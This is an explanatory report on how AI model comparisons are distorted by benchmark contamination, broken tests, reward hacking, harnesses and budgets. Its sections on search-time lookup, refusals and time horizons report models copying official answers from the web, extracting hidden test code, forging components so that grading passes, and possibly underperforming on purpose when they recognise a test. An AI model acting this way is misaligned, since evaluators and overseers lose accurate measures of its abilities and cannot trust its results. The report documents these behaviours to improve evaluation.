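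Contamination means that test questions, answers or close variants were in a model's training data, or that the model could look them up during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes into the training data. A developer may scrape the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. Similar questions may appear in the examples used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. Some developers may also include test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. Even a careful company can contaminate its data by accident, because filters that remove exact copies miss paraphrases.

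A small amount of test material can be enough to inflate scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in total. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. The gain was 18 points on one maths contest and zero on another, so knowing that a test leaked does not tell us how much the leak raised the score.

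Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found large differences in how much of a test four Chinese developers' models reproduced. They tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling in the original. Xiaomi's model reproduced 74%, DeepSeek's 9% and Tencent's 7%.

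Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. Judging by the published figures, it solved all six of the HumanEval problems it did not recite. On GSM8K, the school maths test, it got about 86% of the unrecited problems right, against 91% overall. Either ERNIE is strong even without the leaks, or it had also trained on items it did not recite. The evidence casts doubt on ERNIE's first place without showing that it is the weakest of the models.

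Contamination makes a test less useful even when it affects all models equally. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that prior exposure to a question lowers its power to tell models apart. If two models have both memorized an answer, the question no longer shows which of them could have worked it out.

### Looking up the answers

Models that can browse the web may find the answers online during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three levels of severity: search results that point to the benchmark, detected by matching web addresses; pages that contain the question or its source, detected by measuring how much text the page shared with the question; and pages that contain both the question and the answer, detected by asking another model to judge the page.

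Wang and colleagues mainly studied an agent called Tongyi Deep Research, which found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark but fewer than 3% in another, MedQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. This comparison is rough, since Wang and colleagues did not set out to rank the agents and could see much more of Tongyi's work. But it suggests that one developer's agent can find answers to the same public test far more often than another's.

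Agents that find answers while searching do not always score much higher overall. Wang and colleagues estimated that this inflated scores by up to 4% on a subset of a very hard exam. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all 149 questions in that subset and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches had not led towards a benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents may also search more when a question is hard, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a leak by comparing questions with and without one.

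The effect can be larger in coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied official solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss of about 16 percentage points on the 731-task test. Claude Opus 5, tested with open internet access on a later version of the benchmark, contacted such sites on only 5% of tasks. Testers should therefore state what each model could reach online and, where they allowed browsing, publish its search records.

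### Methods of detection

A model may have memorized test questions during training, and blocking internet access doesn't prevent it from using them. To check for this, testers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Researchers did this for GSM8K in 2024 with a set of problems called GSM1k, and some models scored up to 8% lower on it, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). The new questions may be harder, so testers need to compare how far each model's score falls. If model A drops from 90% to 80% while model B drops from 88% to 86%, the new questions would have to be much harder for A than for B to explain the difference without contamination.

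Anyone with access to the models can run this check. If a model's score doesn't drop, the model may still have seen the old questions, but it can handle new ones of that kind, which is what most users care about. Testers can also alter existing tasks. Qin and colleagues modified 89 programming tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores may have dropped partly because the modified tasks were harder. The two drops were similar, so Kimi stayed ahead.

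Testers can also look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions first made public before and after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. A sudden fall after the cutoff suggests contamination. If accuracy does not fall, any contamination probably made little difference to the score, unless the later questions were easier. Because later questions may differ in difficulty, it helps to test a second model with a different cutoff. The tester also relies on the developer to give the right cutoff, including for fine-tuning data. Some coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live, keep collecting new problems so that testers can make this comparison.

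Testers can also prompt a model to recall details of the test. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem in a coding benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received the problem's identifier, description, official solution and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each turn.
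3. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained.
4. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details. Gemini gave the exact change to a line of code when given only the problem's identifier. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model, so outsiders can't tell which model's score benefited most.

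Recall can also show up during ordinary work. Qin and colleagues looked for cases where Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. An automatic judge found such cases on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some of these matches could be good guesses. For example, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but it might have learnt these from a music textbook. Schaeffer and Räuker had stronger evidence in the study that Qin and colleagues were replicating. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model they tested kept following the rule.

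Recall prompts usually require only ordinary access to a model, but having a base model continue a text is possible only if the developer has released the base model. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not establish that the training data were clean, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for sequences of words from the test. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it gives access to the data can do this. A search that finds nothing rules out exact copies in the data searched, but not paraphrases or copies in data the developer left out. Developers should therefore report which data they searched, what counted as a match, and how their scores change without the matching questions. Whoever compares developers should apply the same checks to every model and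 say which checks they could not run.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI ran its recall test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by having engineers screen an earlier set of problems. Each of the 500 problems comes from a real software project. The model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of contamination and partly because many tests were faulty.

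Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the instructions. One test accepted a solution only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer would have had to guess. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

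The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem would score around 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

A hidden requirement also gives an advantage to a model that remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the software's makers added in a later version. OpenAI didn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, but those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the increase in the best score over the previous six months.

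OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions specified a single space while the hidden test required two. Other tests let incomplete solutions pass.

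Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). The faults included missing software that stopped a test from running and instructions that gave away the solution. Not all 480 tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often to stop irrelevant tests from running. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version and GPT-6 Astra passed 96.9%, but they ran in different harnesses and at different effort settings. The team says that small differences among the strongest systems on this test are not differences in capability.

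The way auditors look for faults can also favour particular models. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from o3's failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. Dan and colleagues examined failures by Claude and GPT models, so they could have missed faults that affect only a Gemini model. They reduced this risk by also comparing the instructions with the tests for every task. Anyone comparing models should report how many faulty items the auditors found and which models' failures they examined, and should rescore every model after the items are repaired.

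A fault in the scoring program can be worse than a few bad questions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents collect and clean trade records. Two frontier models each scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. This was partly because the scorer checked the format of the records and the agent's own description of them, but not whether the records were correct. A set of invented records got the same score as the correct set. Benchmark designers can easily catch this fault by submitting correct, empty and invented answers before they test any models.

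### Refusals

A model may also fail a task because it refuses to try. This is common in tests of hacking or biology, where safeguards may block work that the model could do. Suppose model A completes 60% of the tasks and refuses 15%, while model B completes 65% and refuses 2%. Without refusals, A might complete anywhere from 60% to 75% of the tasks, and B from 65% to 67%. B is more useful to a customer who wants these tasks done, but the scores do not show which model is more capable.

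OpenAI recommends that evaluators report whether refusals affected the results and, if so, in how many attempts. To support a claim about capability, testers should also try to get a version of the model with fewer safeguards from each developer. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final model. If only one developer provides such a version, the comparison will tend to understate what the other's models can do. A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which is harder to detect than an open refusal.

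### Time horizons and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. It has greatly affected METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own, and models often finish such tasks several times faster than people.

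METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Then it fits a curve for the chance of success, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

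where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The people METR hires have little background on each task, so a 2-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and only for this kind of work.

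METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 falls from about 13 hours to about 6 when reward hacks don't count as successes. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

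| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts OpenAI's model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, OpenAI's model would be well ahead.

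METR's usual rule is the best of the three for judging how much work a model does within the rules. But it can understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but this left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so these should be the same for every developer.

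Reviewers can only remove the cheating they find. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which can make shortcuts easier to spot. A rival that withheld its model's reasoning might have more undeserved successes counted and so rank higher. Testers should therefore review every model in the same way, and report how many attempts they disqualified and the score under each rule for counting those attempts.

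Better grading can prevent some cheating without anyone having to catch it. Dan and colleagues showed that, under the old SWE-Bench Pro setup, a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Gemini and Claude Opus 5 sometimes forged missing software components, and these forgeries also passed under the old setup. The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a clean environment and grades them there, so tampering elsewhere has no effect. People still have to check the code changes for forgeries.

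### Private tests

OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. These make contamination much less likely, but they make mistakes harder to find. Outside engineers could check SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks against their instructions and tests. If a private benchmark had contained the same faults, outsiders would have seen only the scores.

Private tests also become less private with use, because an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model. When METR tests open models through outside providers, it requires zero data retention for its private tasks, meaning the provider keeps no copy. An evaluator comparing developers should get the same commitment from each of them and report any refusal.

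A developer may also pay for a test or see it in advance. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard maths problems, and had access to much of it. Epoch held back some problems so it could check OpenAI's results independently. Such access need not lead to cheating, but it gives one company a chance to prepare that its competitors lack.

Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked those that relied on non-public information.

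A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the tasks and keep the rest secret, with an independent reviewer checking both sets. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one has probably benefited from exposure to it. Evaluators can publish the secret tasks after retiring them so that others can look for faults. They should also disclose who wrote and paid for the test, which developers saw any of it and when, how many times each developer's models were tested, and who could veto the results.

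## Experiments that separate the model from the product

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It needs a harness to do this. If Anthropic's model beats OpenAI's when each runs in a different harness, the lead could come from the model, the harness or how well the two fit together. Even with a private and faultless benchmark, a tester can separate these causes only by changing the model and the harness independently.

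### What a harness does at each step

Suppose a tester asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness then runs a loop:

1. It writes a prompt containing the task, its standing instructions, a list of tools and some record of earlier steps.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and works out whether the reply is a request to use a tool, a final answer or something it can't read.
3. If the model asked to run a command, the harness runs it and passes on some or all of the output.
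4. It saves the result, and may summarise the history if this has become too long for the model to read at once.
5. It checks for errors, then retries, continues or stops.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. All of them affect the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts in the next prompt. If the harness drops an error message from the history, even an excellent model can't use it later.

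Some harnesses do so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. On the trade-records benchmark where a simple script nearly matched two frontier models, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. When they corrected only the faulty marking, every model tied because the harness still handled those steps. When they also left those steps to the models, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

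### Running every model in every harness

The standard way to separate the two is a crossed design. The tester runs every model in every harness, on the same tasks and under the same limits, and repeats each run. We can then write each result as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + error

The interaction is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular harness, and the error is the variation between runs. Two models and two harnesses are enough for an example.

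| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 55 | 54 | 54.5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 57 | 54.75 |

A averages half a point more than B, so the model effects are +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Harness 2 averages 4.5 points more than harness 1, so the harness effects are +2.25 and −2.25. Without an interaction, A would score 54.75 + 0.25 − 2.25 = 52.75 in harness 1. It scores 50, so the interaction there is −2.75. The interactions in the other three cells are also either +2.75 or −2.75. More simply, moving to harness 2 raises A's score by 10 points and lowers B's by 1, a difference of 11.

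B leads by 5 points in harness 1, and A leads by 6 in harness 2. A leads by half a point when the scores are averaged over both harnesses, and by 5 when each model uses its better harness. All four are correct answers to which model is ahead, but someone who ran only one harness would see only one of them.

Each effect explains a share of the variation proportional to its square. The squares are about 0.06 for the model, 5.06 for the harness and 7.56 for the interaction, so the choice of model explains under 1% of the variation among these four scores.

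Repeated runs are necessary because some of these differences could be luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten identical runs of a coding benchmark differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5. If that deviation is 1.5 and each pairing in our example had one run, the standard error of the 11-point interaction is 1.5 × √4 = 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. B's 1-point drop has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is too small to distinguish from chance. Four runs per pairing would halve both standard errors but would not show whether the differences hold on new tasks.

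### Experiments that found large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that harnesses often matter more than models when the models are similar in strength and the tasks are long. In one of their main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in the standard harness from Scale AI, the benchmark's creator, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart, so changing the harness seemed to matter about twice as much as the choice among those models.

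The 9.5-point gap is uncertain because it relies on a score of 55.4% that Quesma (2026) lists as self-reported. *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* reports that Augment Code, which sells a competing coding agent, got only 49.75% when it ran Claude Code with the same model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, got 51.4% in a harness with a command line and no other special tools. The harness probably makes a difference, but perhaps nearer 4 to 6 points than 9.5. Since a bare command line did about as well as Claude Code, part of the gap may reflect a weakness in Scale's harness.

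Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses. On a set of 50 coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. These gaps are too large to be chance, but the comparison is between a specialised harness and a general-purpose one that few customers would choose for this work.

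Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a controlled test of three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or summaries of the history. The improved harness added retries and summaries, and the full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
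| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. However, the design made a high ratio likely because the researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that differed greatly. They also count six reversals of order out of nine possible, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, or one attempt in 200.

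*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 means complete agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

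A particular pairing of model and harness can still have a large effect when agreement is high on average. Even on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's maintainers report that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness using Claude Code than in their own, especially after they corrected some grading errors.

Hardy and colleagues also show why a longer test can't solve this problem. If Vm is the variance between models, Vi the variance of the interaction and h the number of harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

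Vm / (Vm + Vi/h)

however many tasks the test has. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.89 with eight. In their data, an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its harness, were already very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. So a leaderboard can be a good guide to which system to buy but a poor guide to whose model is better.

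### Experiments that found small effects

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. But the harnesses failed in different ways. The Goose harness tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, which takes a user longer to discover.

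Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The gap may be partly due to differences in how the harnesses count tokens, which they mention as a possible cause. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per step for one of the models, which is very low for an agent that normally has to reread its history at every step.

Liu and Han ran the most useful experiment on this question, because they compared each harness change with an unchanged rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard coding tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was best overall. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when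 averaged over four models.

The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Liu and Han concluded that OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because, unlike Claude Code, it did not ask the model to continue when a reply exceeded the maximum length. OpenCode lost 33 attempts after such cut-offs, and raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

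Costs varied more than success rates. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it cost only about 8% more. Costs differed partly because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little benefit from the developers' own products. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a very simple harness, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own harness. Both products are designed for people who check in regularly, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help although there was no user.

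Liu and Han also discuss a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Even if harnesses and models varied equally, we would expect twelve scores to span about 1.4 times as many points as five. The actual ratio is 3.4, so models mattered more on this benchmark, but most of the results come from single runs.

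### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of harnesses. Harnesses that work well for coding tend to perform similarly, even when one is a full product and the other is little more than a command line. Researchers found large gaps when they compared a coding harness with one meant for other work, or with one deliberately left without retries and checks. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

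The choice of models matters just as much. A study will find larger differences between models if it includes both weak and strong ones than if it includes only close competitors. Claims about frontier developers usually concern close competitors. A harness effect of 5 points can easily be larger than the gap between two flagships, even though it is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

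A single run can also produce a false harness effect. In Liu and Han's first run of one DeepSeek model on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a gap that looked statistically significant. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Finally, a harness may give a model access to the answers. In early trials with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. They discarded those trials and blocked the internet. If a study allows web search in one harness but not another, the difference in results may be due to cheating.

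### ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules. Players are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, models can play in one of two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

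In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 79% are not comparable because they come from different setups. On the standard setup, Anthropic's model was 8.7 points ahead.

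The order changes again in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Fable 5.2's score is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from the adapted setup too. If so, the adapter raised GPT-6.2's score by 29.7 points and Fable 5.2's by 18.7. The difference between those gains is an interaction of 11 points, coincidentally the same as in the invented example above. GPT-6.2's lead of about 2 points on the adapted setup is weak evidence of greater ability, because both scores are at or near the maximum.

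OpenAI reasonably attributes the harness's large effect to training, in which its models learn to rely on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex preserve. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled to work out the rules of games in a harness that discarded its private reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the history.

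The adapter raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points to 99.9%, but it would not necessarily take every model that high. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the adapter for the result. The run with the adapter was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

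Other models may have had similar room to improve. Strands Agents reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when run in the Strands Agents harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. Strands Agents is describing its own product, but the result is still a reason not to treat the leaderboard score as the limit of what Opus 5 can do.

### Budgets

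A configuration also includes the budget of tokens, money or time. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%. But when METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its preliminary estimate barely changed. A larger budget helps only if the agent would otherwise have run out and can make good use of the extra attempts.

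Budgets, like harnesses, can reverse a ranking. Suppose A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and 60% at $10 each, while B solves 50% and 55% at the same budgets. B is better for a customer who can spend only $1 per task, and A is better for one who can spend $10. Publishing each model's score at several budgets is more informative than naming a winner at one budget.

Testers also have to decide what to hold equal. Developers charge different prices per token, so equal token budgets can cost different amounts. Equal time limits penalise a model whose provider serves it slowly. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and one pairing ran out of time on 10 of its 50 tasks. For someone choosing a product, cost per solved task is often the most useful measure. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

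Agents may also plan differently if they know their budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a prompt that tells the model how many tokens it has, and METR added similar messages to Claude Code and Codex. Testers should give this information to every model or to none.

### One shared harness or each system's best

A shared harness gives every model the same tools, prompt and limits. The case for it is that a comparison should change one thing at a time. A developer can't gain an advantage by spending months preparing its own software for the test, and outsiders can inspect the harness and repeat the experiment.

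A shared harness can suit one developer's models better than another's, even if neither developer wrote it. CAIS ran several models in the same command-line harness, then ran OpenAI's models again in Codex.

| Score on SWE-Bench Pro | Shared harness | Codex | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
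| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

The Claude models did about as well in the shared harness as Anthropic had reported, or better. OpenAI's models did worse, and the smallest scored almost 15 points lower than it had in Codex. Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points in the shared harness, but GPT-5.4 in Codex beat Opus 4.5's shared-harness score by 3.3 points. CAIS's choice of harness was reasonable, but it still seems to have lowered OpenAI's scores more than Anthropic's. To be sure of this, we would also need results for the Claude models in Codex and in Claude Code.

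The case for letting each developer use its best harness is that customers buy the whole product. If OpenAI has written better software around its model, its customers benefit, and a test that removes the software won't measure that benefit. Willison similarly points out that giving every model the same system prompt, as one coding leaderboard does, is important for fairness but doesn't measure the quality of the different harnesses.

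However, "best" can mean that one company tuned its harness for the benchmark while its competitor used an ordinary release. Developers also tend to report these results themselves. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists a top score of 61.5% among models that Scale AI ran in its standard harness, and a top score of 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, among vendor-reported results. The two lists use different harnesses and mostly different models, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either.

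Both sides are right about different claims, which is why OpenAI's advice on evaluations separates controlled comparisons from attempts to get a system's best performance. The strongest design for comparing developers would run every model in a neutral harness and in each developer's own harness. Developers should have equal time to prepare on practice tasks before an independent tester runs the real ones. If developer A's model wins in every harness, the choice of harness doesn't change the winner. If it wins only in A's own harness, A may have the better product, but the results don't support the claim that A has the better model.

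This design is affordable for short tasks. Running each combination of three models and four harnesses three times makes 36 runs, or 7,200 attempts at 200 tasks per run. At about 40 cents an attempt, which is what Liu and Han paid for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard coding tasks, the experiment would cost around $2,900. On ARC-AGI-3, 36 runs at $20,000 each would cost $720,000. Such costs help explain why the results that attract the most attention often come from a single run.

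### System prompts, routing, memory and updates

Similar problems arise with chatbots, which most people use rather than coding agents. A chatbot's system prompt can change how long, cautious or friendly its answers are. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the same prompt may help one model more than another. A tester can estimate a system prompt's effect by running each model with its own prompt, with its competitor's and with none.

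Some products also choose a model automatically. Suppose an app sends 30% of questions to a strong model that answers 90% correctly, and the rest to a cheaper one that answers 75% correctly. Users get correct answers 79.5% of the time, although a direct test of the strong model would give 90%. Testing through the app may still misrepresent ordinary use, because the app might send hard benchmark questions to the strong model far more often than it sends ordinary ones. The tester needs questions that resemble normal use, and preferably a record of which model answered each one.

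Memory makes the same app a different product for different users. An assistant that has stored a year of someone's preferences might give them better answers, or repeat an old misunderstanding. Tests on new accounts can't detect either effect, so testers should also use accounts with a fixed, realistic history.

Many people never change the default settings, and a developer might offer an excellent model in a menu that few users open. Testers should therefore keep the defaults, and report them, when making claims about ordinary users. To test what the products can do, they should choose the best settings for each competitor.

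Developers can also change a model or system prompt without changing the product's name. If a tester runs one product in March and another in May, an update could account for any difference between them. It is better to test both on the same days, in alternating order, and to repeat a small fixed set of questions throughout the study. A sudden change in the answers to those questions would suggest an update, although small changes may be random variation.

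### The same model in two chatbots

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a German university's own chatbot, which also used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The study surveyed 526 students and employees. The 116 who regularly used both chatbots rated their trust in the university's at 3.60 on a five-point scale, against 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also had fewer privacy concerns about the university's chatbot and reported noticing fewer hallucinations in it (3.23 against 3.85). They rated the two almost equally useful.

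The researchers then tested both chatbots. On 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. This is the opposite of what users' impressions suggested, but the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, treating the two sets of answers as independent. On a test of recognising hallucinations in 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly more accurate, at 71.9% against 70.1%. These results give no good reason to think the university's chatbot was more truthful, but they do not establish that it was less truthful.

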